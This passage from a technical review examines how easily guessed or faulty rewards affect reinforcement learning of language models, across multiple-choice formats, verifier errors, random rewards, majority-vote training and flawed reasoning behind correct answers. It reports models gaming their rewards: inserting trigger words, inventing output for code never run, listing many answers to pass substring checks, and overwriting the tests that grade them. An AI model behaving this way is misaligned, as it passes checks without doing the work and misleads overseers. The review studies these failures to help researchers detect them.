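These gains call for some caution. Guo and colleagues repeated the medical runs with three random seeds, but the averages they list for training on the original questions, 39.3% and 48.6%, are almost exactly those of the untrained models in the main results. The repeats therefore seem to confirm a gain over no training, but not over ordinary training. A separate trial on law questions includes all three conditions. Curation scored 71.1% and the original options 68.3%, a difference of about three questions on a test of roughly 100. In the paper's worked example, the final three distractors are word for word the three that the procedure first discarded as too weak. Unless that is a misprint, the measurement of distractor strength is noisy.

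Curation did make the rewards more accurate. In a sample of 200 pairs of responses to MedQA questions, the share that combined a correct answer with flawed reasoning fell from 26% to 11%. Flawed reasoning therefore earned a reward less often, but this doesn't establish that the trained model reasons better. Tempting distractors also bring a new risk that an option meant to be wrong is actually correct. For 222 of 5,000 questions, the generator at some point produced an option with the same meaning as the correct answer, such as thiamine for vitamin B1, and a separate check had to remove it.

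### Discounting questions that look unsolvable

Schumann and Riezler left the options alone and reduced the weight of questions on which correct answers look like luck. They call a question solvable for a model if the model's true success rate, μ, is higher than the 1/n expected from blind guessing. The true rate is unknown, but a group of G responses with c correct ones gives an estimate. If every success rate is equally plausible beforehand, then

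P(solvable) = P(μ > 1/n), with μ distributed as Beta(1 + c, 1 + G − c)

The Beta distribution describes how plausible each success rate is after those G attempts, and the formula uses it to calculate the probability that the success rate is above 1/n. Training then multiplies every advantage in the group by this probability. The table shows the result for a correct response to a five-option question when the group has 32 responses. The unadjusted advantage is 1 − c/32 because the paper's version of GRPO does not divide by the standard deviation.

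| Correct responses out of 32 | P(solvable) | Advantage before | Advantage after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6% | 0.97 | 0.006 |
| 4 | 18% | 0.88 | 0.16 |
| 6 | 50% | 0.81 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 95% | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| 16 | almost 100% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The adjustment removes practically all of the advantage from a single correct response, which would otherwise get the largest advantage. This effect is weaker when the answer space is larger. With 1,000 possible answers, one correct response out of 32 makes the question 99.9% likely to be solvable, so the adjustment barely changes the advantage.

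Like the classical correction for guessing, the formula accounts only for uniform guessing, so a model that finds the right option 60% of the time by elimination passes easily. The adjustment can also suppress good reasoning when a very tempting distractor keeps a model's success rate below 1/n on a question it occasionally solves properly. Combining the adjustment with curated distractors, which are meant to lower the success rate, could therefore make this second error more common.

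On AQuA, Schumann and Riezler found that P(solvable) closely followed the share of questions with at least one process-correct response among 32, as judged by GPT-4.1. Part of that match is automatic, because a question with more responses that reach the correct answer has more chances to include a process-correct one. GPT-4.1 seems reliable as a judge of mathematics. Its judgments matched human judgments on 97% of 200 solutions and were stricter in every disagreement.

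The shape of the adjusted advantage is based on the paper's fine-tuning test, in which Llama 2 7B learned most from questions with an intermediate number of correct answers. The adjusted advantage of a correct response equals the share of wrong answers multiplied by P(solvable), which reproduces that pattern. But each set of 2,000 training responses came from different questions, so faulty answer keys or badly worded questions might also explain why the model learned so little from the hardest ones.

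In reinforcement learning on AQuA, the adjustment improved a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3 model's reasoning more than its answers, on average across three runs.

| Test | Correct answers, ordinary | Correct answers, adjusted | Sound reasoning among correct answers, ordinary | Sound reasoning among correct answers, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA | 58.9% | 59.5% | 63.7% | 65.0% |
| MATH, multiple-choice | 62.5% | 62.6% | 46.3% | 50.0% |
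| GSM8K, multiple-choice | 77.4% | 78.2% | 71.2% | 73.5% |

An 8-billion-parameter model that guessed where or when a photograph was taken showed the same pattern. When it was trained and tested on the same task, the share of its correct answers that had sound reasoning rose by about five points, while accuracy rose by about half a point. The figures for photographs are less certain because the comparison with human judgements covered only mathematics. The adjustment also made answers less varied, and the AQuA-trained model solved fewer questions when given four attempts at each.

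The gains are small, but they show why accuracy is a poor measure of the harm from guessing. On the multiple-choice version of MATH, reasoning improved by 3.7 points while accuracy rose by 0.1. Measuring accuracy alone, as in the option-count experiment, would have missed the improvement in reasoning.

### Rewarding a number or the work behind it

An experiment can keep a problem's wording the same and change which part of the response the reward checks. Alam and Rastogi (2025) did this in *Limits of Generalization in RLVR* with the longest increasing subsequence problem. The task is to select as many numbers as possible from a list, keeping their original order, so that each is larger than the one before. For the list 797, 476, 335, 452, 606, the longest selection is 335, 452, 606, which has length 3.

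Alam and Rastogi trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on lists of 5 to 16 numbers, each with exactly one longest subsequence. Every prompt asked for both the selection and its length, and they rewarded either the correct length or the exact selection. The length was always a small integer, but a list of 16 numbers allows more than 65,000 selections. For each of 428 test lists, they took the most common answer among 256 samples.

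The model rewarded for the correct length got the length right 58% of the time but the selection right only about 8% of the time. Rewarding the correct selection instead raised length accuracy to 63% and selection accuracy to 42%. The difference in selection accuracy is less informative than its size suggests, because the first model's reward did not depend on reporting the selection correctly. Length accuracy is the fairer measure, and rewarding the selection, which is the harder target, improved it by five points. A third reward, which gave partial credit for getting the beginning of the selection right, improved it by 12 points.

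When only the length counted, the model stopped writing out its reasoning after a few updates. A small bonus for showing its thinking kept responses long, but nearly all of them contained Python code that the model never worked through, and accuracy ended up about the same. Response length is therefore weak evidence that a model is reasoning.

Alam and Rastogi argue that the model had learned superficial rules for estimating the length. Simple features of the list explained 74% of the variance in its answers, whereas the untrained model's answers were unpredictable. But the same features explained 78% of the variance for the model rewarded for the exact selection. Several of the features are approximate solutions to the problem, so the answers of any model that does well can be predicted from them. The model's failure to produce the selection is therefore better evidence of a shortcut than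 the predictability of its answers.

Their second problem, activity scheduling, shows that a guessable reward doesn't always lead to shortcuts. The model had to choose as many non-overlapping activities as possible from a list of up to 16. Rewarding only the number of activities raised the share of exactly correct schedules from 0.4% to 34%, though rewarding the exact schedule did better, at 72%. Activity scheduling can be solved by repeatedly choosing the compatible activity that finishes first, while the increasing subsequence problem is harder. Perhaps a small answer space does most harm when an estimate is much easier to find than a solution.

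A model that gave a correct schedule had not necessarily found it by the method it wrote out. The trained models often began by listing the activities in order of finishing time, as the simple method requires, but got that order exactly right only about 2% of the time. A larger answer space makes a lucky answer less likely, but the written explanation can still be wrong.

### Letters, short answers and lists in medicine

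In a medical comparison, the format with the most possible answers did worst. In *Single Answer Is Not Enough*, Taveekitworachai, Pongjirapat and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on versions of one medical dataset that asked for a letter, a short answer or a ranked list of possible answers. They then tested each model on all three formats. A language model graded the short answers and lists, and a list counted as correct if the right answer appeared anywhere in it.

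| Training format | Multiple-choice test | Short-answer test | Ranked-list test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.4% | 43.2% | 40.0% |
| Multiple choice | 39.3% | 46.3% | 40.1% |
| Short answer | 36.8% | 25.2% | 3.6% |
| Ranked list | 22.4% | 19.0% | 56.6% |

The model gave better short answers after training on multiple-choice questions than after training on short-answer questions, and short-answer training left it far worse than before. This happened because the verifier accepted any response that contained the correct answer as a substring, so the model learned to give several answers instead of one. Without options, a single blind guess was almost certain to fail, but the model could submit many guesses in one response.

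The choice of verifier had a similarly large effect on list training. In a variant where a language model judge decided the reward, replacing GPT-4.1 mini with Gemini 2.5 Flash raised the trained model's short-answer accuracy from 30.4% to 43.2%. This 12.8-point gain is larger than most effects of option count in the experiments above, so an apparent difference between answer formats can easily be due to a difference in verifiers.

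Much of the multiple-choice gain from training may be better formatting. The untrained model scored 13.4%, below what blind guessing would earn on these tests, which suggests that many of its answers were in an unreadable form. A prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning raised the score to 31.2% without any training. AlphaMed, an existing model trained from the same Qwen model on the same multiple-choice data, reached 40.5% on multiple choice but only 9.5% on short answers. Taveekitworachai and colleagues suggest that its longer training or a difference in the reward may be responsible. Training on options can therefore leave a model's ability to answer without them intact or badly damaged.

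### Turning open tasks into two-option questions

Some researchers have gone in the opposite direction, turning open tasks into choices between two answers, the smallest possible answer space. Creative writing has no answer key, so reinforcement learning usually depends on a reward model, a separate model trained to predict which responses people prefer. In *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) instead showed the model being trained a request and two existing responses, one of which had been preferred in earlier data, and asked which was better. A simple program could check the choice, but random guessing would be right half the time.

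They trained on about 20,000 such questions and tested the models on seven benchmarks of writing, conversation and following instructions. The average score was higher than with training against a reward model, by 3.29 points for a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, 2.30 for an 8-billion-parameter one, and 0.50 for a model without built-in reasoning. The 3.29-point comparison used different prompts for the two methods. When both used the same prompts, the gain was 1.75 points.

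Guessing letters can't raise scores on tests that ask for a piece of writing, so the model must have learned something that carried over. This agrees with the theory that a model can still learn from a noisy reward as long as good reasoning succeeds more often than bad. The preference data alone doesn't explain the gain. A standard method that trains directly on the same pairs of responses, without multiple-choice questions, reached only 33.8 points, compared with 40.8 for the multiple-choice training.

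However, the two-option questions did not work well on their own. Responses became very short, and Zhang and colleagues had to add some reward-model training, with a low weight, on 5% of the prompts in another dataset. It is unclear how much of the gain depends on that addition, but *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) suggests it could matter. On the same varied web prompts, a model trained with a verifier scored 35.1 on AlpacaEval 2, a test of open-ended responses, while one trained with a reward model scored 47.8. That verifier checked answers to factual and mathematical questions, not judgements about writing, so the result does not contradict Zhang and colleagues' findings.

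Zhang and colleagues compared a two-option reward with a reward model, but not with four-option or ten-option rewards. Their result shows that a two-option reward can be useful, but not whether it is as useful as one that is harder to guess.

### What no experiment has isolated

The strongest evidence for wider answer spaces comes from the subsequence experiment, which kept the questions and prompts the same, and from the one-sided transfer between two and ten options in the 14-billion-parameter model. The evidence for better distractors comes mainly from comparing weak and strong ones with the count fixed at two, where the benefit came almost entirely from avoiding weak distractors. The two findings are compatible, because a wider format helps only if the extra answers are plausible to the model.

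None of these experiments changed only the number of possible answers. Adding options also introduced new distractors and an unfamiliar format, removing options required a different verifier, and rewarding a whole subsequence checked more of the work as well as making a correct guess less likely. A future experiment could use problems with large integer answers and have the model report only the remainder after dividing the answer by 2, 10 or 1,000. The problems and the exact check would stay the same, there would be no options to eliminate, and little would change except the chance of guessing correctly. Testing the trained models on the full answers and inspecting their reasoning would show whether easier guessing had led them to learn worse methods or had only slowed their learning.

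## Training experiments with faulty or uninformative rewards

Researchers can measure the harm from unearned rewards more directly by deliberately rewarding wrong answers and testing what the model has learned. The outcome depends more on whether the model can learn to produce the rewarded wrong answers than on how many there are.

### Random errors and errors a model can learn to trigger

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of verifier error. With random errors, the verifier misjudges wrong answers, or right ones, with a fixed probability, whatever else the response contains. Systematic errors depend on the question and the response. For example, a verifier might accept every response that contains a certain word, and a model can learn to write that word.

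Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B trained on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, with errors built into the verifier. Both models started at roughly 20% accuracy. Training lasted 500 steps and used each question only once, so the models could not memorise answers. The table gives their accuracy on 500 new questions after training.

| Verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Makes no errors | 85.6% | 93.5% |
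| Accepts half of all wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of all right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepts any answer within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors did fairly little damage. Egashira and colleagues conclude that they delay learning without much affecting final performance, though OLMo trained with random rejections was still 13.5 points behind when training stopped. Rad and colleagues had found random acceptances more harmful than random rejections in their code experiment. Their growth equation allows for both results. At equal J, random acceptances make rewards noisier than random rejections do while fewer than half of a model's answers are right, and the reverse holds once more than half are right. The code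 model never got more than 21% right, while OLMo ended far above half. Qwen also rose above half but lost slightly more from random acceptances, so this difference in noise is at best part of the explanation.

The systematic errors did more damage. When the verifier accepted answers within 10%, nearly every wrong answer earned a reward by about step 50. Almost all rollouts in a group then had the same reward, so learning stalled. With "Certainly" as the trigger, the models opened with that word and then reasoned mostly correctly, but they had no further incentive to improve. With "python", they wrote Python-like code, which was never run, and made up its output.

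The share of wrong answers that a verifier accepts at the start predicts this damage poorly. In one variant, the verifier accepted near misses only on one side of the right answer. It accepted fewer wrong answers than the two-sided version as a result, but the models ended up worse, especially OLMo.

To predict which triggers are dangerous, Egashira and colleagues calculated each one's conditional advantage, which is the average advantage that responses containing the trigger would have under an error-free verifier. It is positive if those responses tend to be right more often than others. They then trained OLMo 51 times, each time with a different three-word trigger. Four of the runs illustrate the pattern.

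| Phrase that earned a reward | Share of initial responses | Conditional advantage | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

Common phrases associated with wrong answers led to collapse. One such phrase, "reason step by", comes from the prompt, and the model learned to repeat the prompt instead of solving the problem. Phrases associated with right answers led to a plateau. A rarer phrase associated with wrong answers, such as "let me verify", did little harm, presumably because correct answers became common before the phrase did. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote the trigger "python" during training, so it couldn't exploit it, and it learned about as well as with an error-free verifier.

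### Which kind of error a guess resembles

A uniform guess among n options resembles a random error in the reward. A response with flawed reasoning earns a reward with probability 1/n, whatever the model writes. This holds only for new questions, because a model can memorise the answer to a question it sees more than once in training.

A reliable format cue resembles a learnable trigger. If the longest option is usually correct, a model can learn to pick the longest option on every question, including new ones. The damage would also be harder to notice than in the arithmetic experiment, because the model's answers would be right. Its accuracy would keep rising on questions with the same cue, and only inspecting its reasoning or testing it without the cue would reveal the problem.

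Egashira and colleagues also tested cues that work only some of the time, as most do. When the verifier accepted wrong answers containing "python" 80% of the time instead of always, learning was much slower but no longer collapsed completely. Qwen's accuracy fell at first and started to recover after about 100 steps. At 50%, the models stopped exploiting the trigger and learned almost normally. A cue that works half the time may be fairly harmless if the model can soon do better by reasoning, as it could on these sums, but on questions the model can rarely solve, the cue would remain its best method.

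Using an error-free verifier at every tenth step mostly prevented the plateaus, while preventing the "python" collapse required using it at every second step. In most cases the models still learned to produce the trigger, but they combined it with correct reasoning.

### The pattern across 58 studies

In their survey of studies published up to September 2026, Gupta and Joshi conclude that the structure of verifier errors matters more than their rate, which supports the same distinction. In one study they cite, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, a 500-problem test drawn from MATH, although the verifier reversed every reward on 40% of the questions. The model reached 75.9% without the reversals. In another study, the judge was a language model that tended to approve responses that opened with a stock phrase. By the end of training, 94% of the outputs consisted of the words "Thought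 Process:".

The survey also has evidence that random errors can be harmful. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the verifier reversed the rewards on 30% of questions. In one study, reversing the rewards of 10% of individual responses led to a loss of 3.0 to 4.7 points, while reversing those of up to 15% of whole groups led to a loss of less than 2. The larger loss is more relevant here because lucky guesses affect individual responses, although those reversals also rejected right answers.

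A third kind of error, between random errors and triggers, is tied to a particular question. A model can't carry such an error over to other questions, but the error doesn't average out either. When researchers replaced correct answers in the key with wrong answers the model had given, average accuracy on five mathematics tests fell by 1.5 points with 10% of the key replaced and by 9.8 points with all of it replaced.

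Gupta and Joshi warn that the evidence is narrow. Of the 46 studies that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, and several central results each come from a single run. The choice of model can change the outcome. For example, when eight models could overwrite the tests that graded them, only two learned to do so from reinforcement learning alone.

### Weak tests in a real training set

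The arithmetic experiment used artificial errors, while *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* measured the effect of errors that occur naturally in MBPP, a set of short Python problems with about three tests each. One group of models trained with those tests and another with roughly 100 automatically generated tests per problem. The groups were otherwise trained identically, on 250 problems for 400 steps, with five random seeds each. The study was preregistered, meaning that the researchers fixed its main analyses and the margin for calling a difference harmless before the data existed.

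The weak tests inflated training scores by 8.4 points, but the models trained on them learned almost as much as those trained with the stronger tests. On 292 held-out problems, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct scored only 0.20 points higher after training with the stronger tests. The upper 95% confidence bound on that difference was 0.75 points, half the 1.5-point margin.

The false positives were concentrated on a minority of problems. Before training, the study sampled 16 programs per problem from the untrained model and counted how many passed the weak tests but failed the strong ones. This flagged 77 of the 250 training problems as leaky. During training, 45.9% of the accepted programs on those problems failed the strong tests, compared with 2.1% on the rest.

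Some of the accepted programs that failed the strong tests were correct, because automatically generated tests can reject correct code or use invalid inputs. An audit of all 2,821 such programs found that 47.6% (95% interval, 36% to 61%) had real bugs and were rewarded anyway. The share was 69% in the first version of the audit and fell as reviewers found more faults in the tests.

An average over 292 problems can hide harm to a few of them. The models trained with weak tests did 1.60 points worse on the 47 held-out problems that were leaky by the same measure. On 81 held-out MBPP problems with no measured leak, the difference was 0.03 points. The loss on the leaky problems lowers the overall average by about a quarter of a point, enough to account for the entire 0.20-point gap. If the other problems were unaffected, the bound of 0.75 points would allow a loss of nearly 5 points on the leaky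 ones.

The evidence for this local harm is weak. The analysis came after the results were known, and five problems account for 60% of the loss. The difference went the other way by 1.39 points in a second model family, and in a third it was positive but too uncertain to interpret. The experiment shows only that local harm could have gone unnoticed.

A weak test accepts the same wrong program every time, so its errors are not random, yet the models didn't learn to exploit them. One likely reason is that each error is specific to one problem. A wrong program that passes the tests for sorting a list doesn't help on a problem about prime numbers, whereas "Certainly" works on every problem. The models also seem to have written these wrong programs before training. On 9 of the 11 problems with the most persistent false positives, programs with the same wrong outputs made up at least as large a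 share of accepted programs before training as after.

Training could still have reinforced mistakes. In about 12% of the groups with at least one accepted program, every accepted program failed the strong tests, so all the positive advantage went to false positives. Runs of 800 steps in two other model families showed no increase in the share of such groups, although in one family a rise of four points would probably have gone undetected. All of these models had between 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, and a more capable model might find more general weaknesses in the tests.

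### Random rewards that raised test scores

A reward that is unrelated to the answer has a J of zero, so in theory it should teach a model nothing. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Spurious Rewards* that such a reward could still raise scores a great deal. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training, with five rewards.

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
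|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 points |
| The untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 points |
| A specific wrong answer that the model often gave | 24.1 points |
| A coin flip | 21.4 points |
| Putting any answer in the required box | 13.8 points |

The gains were mostly specific to Qwen. Models from the Llama and OLMo families barely improved with the uninformative rewards, and some got worse. Shao and colleagues attribute the difference to the fact that Qwen2.5-Math, even before this training, often worked through problems in Python code without running it. Its answers were right 60.9% of the time when it did this and 28.0% when it did not. All the uninformative rewards raised the share of responses with such code from 65% to about 90% or more. Prompts that encouraged the model to write code this way also raised its scores, which suggests that the accuracy gap is not just a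 result of the model writing code on easier problems.

Coin-flip rewards can reinforce behavior even though the advantages they produce average zero. The 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* attributes this to clipping, a part of GRPO that limits how much a single update can change a token's probability. The limit is proportional to the current probability, so if it is 20%, a token at 2% can rise only to 2.4%, while one at 80% can rise to 96%. Random rewards could therefore strengthen what the model already tends to do, which happened to help in Qwen's case.

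Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suggest instead that Qwen's training data included the test problems. They gave models only the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the problem word for word 54.6% of the time and gave the correct final answer 53.6% of the time. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On problems compiled after Qwen2.5's release, Qwen's figures fell to 0% and 2%. For many MATH-500 problems, then, Qwen's effective answer space may have contained little besides the memorised answer.

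Part of the gain also came from a low starting point. Qwen's untrained models did much worse on questions in the official chat format than on questions in plain text. According to Wu and colleagues, most of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's improvement only raised it to the score it could already reach without that format.

To test the rewards on problems that no model could have memorised, they generated random arithmetic expressions with 5 or 10 steps. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B until it did better than the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers instead of right ones made performance collapse. Shao and colleagues also found that correct rewards had a clear advantage on AIME 2025, which was written after the models' training data ended. The other rewards changed scores there by between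 −0.4 and +4.5 points.

The clean test is good evidence that random rewards do not generally teach mathematics, but weaker evidence that memorisation caused the gains on MATH-500. Besides removing the model's exposure to the problems, the test used only arithmetic, and training with correct rewards gave partial credit for answers close to the right one. Memorisation alone also doesn't explain why a random reward would bring out remembered answers, so Wu and colleagues rely on clipping as well. The two accounts differ mainly over whether clipping strengthened a way of working through problems or the recall of answers.

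Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute both explanations in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. They derived limits on clipping's effect and argue that it is too small to work as a learning signal. They say clipping lowers the entropy of the model's outputs, making its responses more predictable, but they found that lower entropy did not guarantee better scores. They also report gains from random rewards in Llama models and in QwQ, another reasoning model, so contamination of Qwen2.5-Math cannot be the whole explanation.

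For example, suppose a model gives the right answer to a problem 40% of the time and each of two wrong answers 30% of the time. If its outputs become so predictable that it always gives its most common answer, its accuracy rises from 40% to 100%, although it has learned nothing about the problem. On a problem where its most common answer is wrong, the same change lowers accuracy to zero. Egashira and colleagues report a similar gain in Qwen3-1.7B before any training. Lowering the sampling temperature, which controls how random the outputs are, from the standard 1 to 0.6 raised the share of sums it solved from 20.6% to 53.3%.

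Researchers still dispute why random rewards produce gains. Whatever the cause, an improvement after training with an easily guessed reward does not show that the model learned anything from the reward, especially for Qwen on an old benchmark. The 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends including a run with uninformative rewards as a control and testing several model families.

### A model's own majority vote as the answer key

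Some methods use no answer key. In *TTRL* (2025), a model answers each question 64 times, the most common answer is treated as correct, and training rewards the responses that match it. The method trains directly on the test questions, without their answers. According to Gupta and Joshi, it raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on AIME 2024 from 12.9% to 40.2%.

They also report that only 37% of the majority answers were correct at the start of training, but 92% of the rewards were. When the majority answer is wrong, most other wrong answers don't match it, so they correctly earn no reward. *TR-ICRL* (2026), which gives a model feedback in its prompt instead of retraining it, calls this effect the "lucky reward". On AIME 2024, 17% of its majority answers and 72% of its rewards were correct.

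The effect depends on the size of the answer space. If the majority answer is wrong, the verifier rewards responses that give it and rejects correct ones, so only responses that give some other wrong answer get the reward they should. The table gives J for three invented questions, based on whether the answers are correct rather than on the reasoning.

| | Yes or no | Four options | Open answer |
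|---|---|---|---|
| Responses giving the wrong majority answer | 60% | 40% | 20% |
| Responses giving the right answer | 40% | 30% | 5% |
| Responses giving other wrong answers | 0% | 30% | 75% |
| Correct rewards | 0% | 30% | 75% |
| J | −1 | −0.57 | −0.21 |

When the majority answer to a yes/no question is wrong, every response gets the wrong reward. On the open question, three quarters of the rewards are correct, but J is still negative. Only responses that give the wrong majority answer have a positive advantage, so training on that question alone would move the model away from the right answer. *TRUER* (2026) makes a related point about MATH-500, where correctly rejected answers keep overall reward accuracy high and hide the false positives.

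A wide answer space helps more when training covers many questions. On a question with a correct majority, J is 1. If 37% of majority answers are correct and the rest of the questions look like the open one in the table, the average J is about +0.24. With yes/no questions, it would be −0.26. These averages are rough because they weight all questions equally, and few models would get only 37% of majority answers right on yes/no questions. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) also examines whether the errors in majority-vote rewards share a component across whole batches of questions. If they do not, they should partly cancel out.

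Taking more votes makes the majority label more likely to match the answer the model gives most often, even when that answer is wrong. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) proved this for questions with two possible answers in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*. If a model's responses are wrong 60% of the time, the majority answer is wrong 79% of the time with 15 responses and about 95% of the time with 65.

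They also ran TTRL on open-ended and multiple-choice mathematics. The table compares MATH-500 with the mathematics questions in MMLU-Pro, which have up to ten options. All five models were instruction-tuned.

| Model | MATH-500, before | MATH-500, after | MMLU-Pro maths, before | MMLU-Pro maths, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 50.7% | 62.3% | 39.5% | 10.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 40.3% | 57.4% | 43.5% | Collapsed |
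| Qwen2.5-3B | 63.5% | 70.9% | 53.6% | 46.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 73.2% | 77.9% | 55.2% | 65.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.0% | 79.5% | 72.4% | 76.1% |

Every model improved on the open questions. On the multiple-choice questions, the two strongest models improved and the other three got worse. Low initial accuracy alone doesn't explain the declines, because Llama started with similar accuracy on both tests, yet it gained 17 points on the open questions and its training collapsed on the multiple-choice ones. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model ended close to the multiple-choice score it would get by always choosing the same letter.

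These results fit the arithmetic, but they don't prove that the number of possible answers was responsible, because the two tests also contain different problems. A wide answer space also doesn't guarantee that training will work. Training collapsed on AIME 2025 for the smallest Qwen model and Llama, which both started below 1%. The algorithm matters as well. Wang and colleagues' method, which makes more cautious updates when the vote is close, raised the smallest Qwen model to 45.3% on the MMLU-Pro questions.

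Average scores can hide losses here too. Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, tracked individual problems through majority-vote training of three models. They classified 21.6% of the problems as degraded, meaning the model could solve them at first but became less accurate. Only 0.7% were newly learned. Most of the improvement came from more consistent answers to problems the models could already solve.

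In the most extreme case, Llama-3.2-3B got worse on 53.8% of MATH-500 problems, although its overall score rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. Lin and colleagues describe the losses as irreversible, but many must have been partial, because the other problems could contribute at most 46.2 points to the final score and the remaining 5.9 must have come from problems that got worse. Among the problems that ended up degraded or always wrong, the right answer initially won the vote about 58% of the time, but it almost never did by the last third of training. Once a wrong answer takes the lead, each update makes it more common and therefore more likely to win the next vote.

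Longer training makes this worse. Gupta and Joshi report that on large training sets, rewards that a model generates for itself eventually led to collapse in every case one study examined. In one majority-vote run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps, while the reward kept rising. In another study, obtaining correct answers for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers targeted particular problems, but not when they picked them at random.

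## Inspections of the reasoning behind correct answers

Reading the reasoning behind answers that a verifier accepted is a more direct way to find unearned rewards. Researchers differ widely in how much rigour they demand of that reasoning.

### Six kinds of false positive

In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with rewards for correct final answers, then read its solutions. They sampled four responses to each of 170 questions from four mathematics tests. Annotators with advanced mathematical training found flawed reasoning behind 152 of the model's 403 correct answers, or 38%. The paper sorts 131 cases into six kinds.

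| Kind | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected preconditions | Divides by x without checking that x is not zero | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancels the 6s in 16/64 and gets 1/4 | 22 |
| Inductive overgeneralisation | Tests n = 1, 2 and 3 and declares a rule true for every n | 21 |
| Miracle steps | Writes the correct answer after steps that do not lead to it | 21 |
| Unverified assumptions | Assumes that the largest triangle is equilateral, which happens to be true | 18 |
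| Outcome irrelevance | Finds x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |

Only some of these answers were lucky. A solver who divides by x without ruling out x = 0, and then finds that x is 2, has left a gap that many mathematicians would overlook, though a strict examiner would penalise it. In miracle steps and numerical coincidences, the written work doesn't support the answer. Those two kinds make up a third of the cases, or about a tenth of the model's correct answers.

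One of the paper's examples shows how a wrong method can succeed. A process reflects a point in the x-axis, moves it up by 2 and then reflects it in the y-axis. After six applications, a starting point S₀ has moved to S₆ = (−7, −1), and the question asks for S₀. To go back one application, a solver has to undo all three operations. The model counted each undone operation as a whole application:

1. It reflected (−7, −1) in the y-axis and called the result, (7, −1), S₅.
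2. It moved that point down by 2 and called the result, (7, −3), S₄.
3. It reflected that point in the x-axis and called the result, (7, 3), S₃.
4. It repeated the three operations, arrived at (−7, −1) and called it S₀.

The model had undone two applications instead of six. But two applications return any point to where it started, so S₀ and S₆ are the same point and the answer is correct. Had the question specified five applications, the same method would have given (−7, 1) instead of (7, 3). This false positive arose because two applications cancel out, not because the answer space was small, since any pair of coordinates was a possible answer.

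To see whether stronger models make such mistakes, Mang and colleagues chose 32 hard questions. Their small model had answered each one correctly at least once in 32 attempts, but its reasoning was flawed every time. Four leading models of 2025 then answered each question once. Human annotators found false positives in 4 of 29 correct answers from GPT-5, 8 of 27 from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11 of 26 from Claude Sonnet 4 and 12 of 25 from o4-mini. These models are now dated, and the rates are much higher than on ordinary questions because of how the questions were selected. Also, o4-mini often left out steps, which made its reasoning hard to judge.

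For larger samples, the study used Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge. The researchers compared its verdicts with human ones on 859 correct answers from the original model and a second model they had trained with rewards for its reasoning. Humans found fault with only nine of the 471 solutions Gemini approved, but they judged 93 of the 388 it flagged to be sound. These mistaken flags made up 24% of all its flags, although the paper describes them as very rare. The false-positive rate was 45% by Gemini's verdicts and 35% by the human ones.

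### What the direct-answer test can distinguish

Mang and colleagues suspected that miracle steps came from answers the model already had available. They had the model answer without writing out any steps and collected 64 candidate answers per problem using beam search, which finds a model's most probable outputs. The candidates included the correct answer for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the test. They included it for 83% of problems with miracle steps and 63% of problems with other false positives.

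They argue that guessable answers cannot explain these rates. AIME allows 1,000 answers, and OlympiadBench, another of the four tests, accepts formulas, intervals and functions. They consider memorisation a significant contributor but acknowledge that the evidence is only correlational.

The test rules out blind guessing among all the answers the format allows, because 64 different guesses would include the right AIME answer only 6.4% of the time. But a model can also use cues in the question to narrow the possibilities, and two of the paper's examples suggest that this happened.

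One AIME question concerns a triangle whose circumscribed circle has radius 13, and its answer is 468. The paper lists 13 of the model's candidate answers, 12 of which are multiples of 13. Only 77 of the 1,000 possible AIME answers are multiples of 13, so 64 guesses could cover most of them. Another question asks how many whole numbers up to 2024 have a certain property. The answer, 809, is two fifths of 2024, rounded down. The model's candidates include 1012, 675, 506 and 1350, which are within one of a half, a third, a quarter and two thirds of 2024.

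These lists show that the model could find the correct answer without having memorised it, but they don't rule out memorisation, because beam search also returns less likely candidates when a model has memorised the answer. A memorised answer should usually be at or near the top of the list, so the share of problems on which the correct answer comes first would be more informative than the share on which it appears anywhere among 64 candidates.

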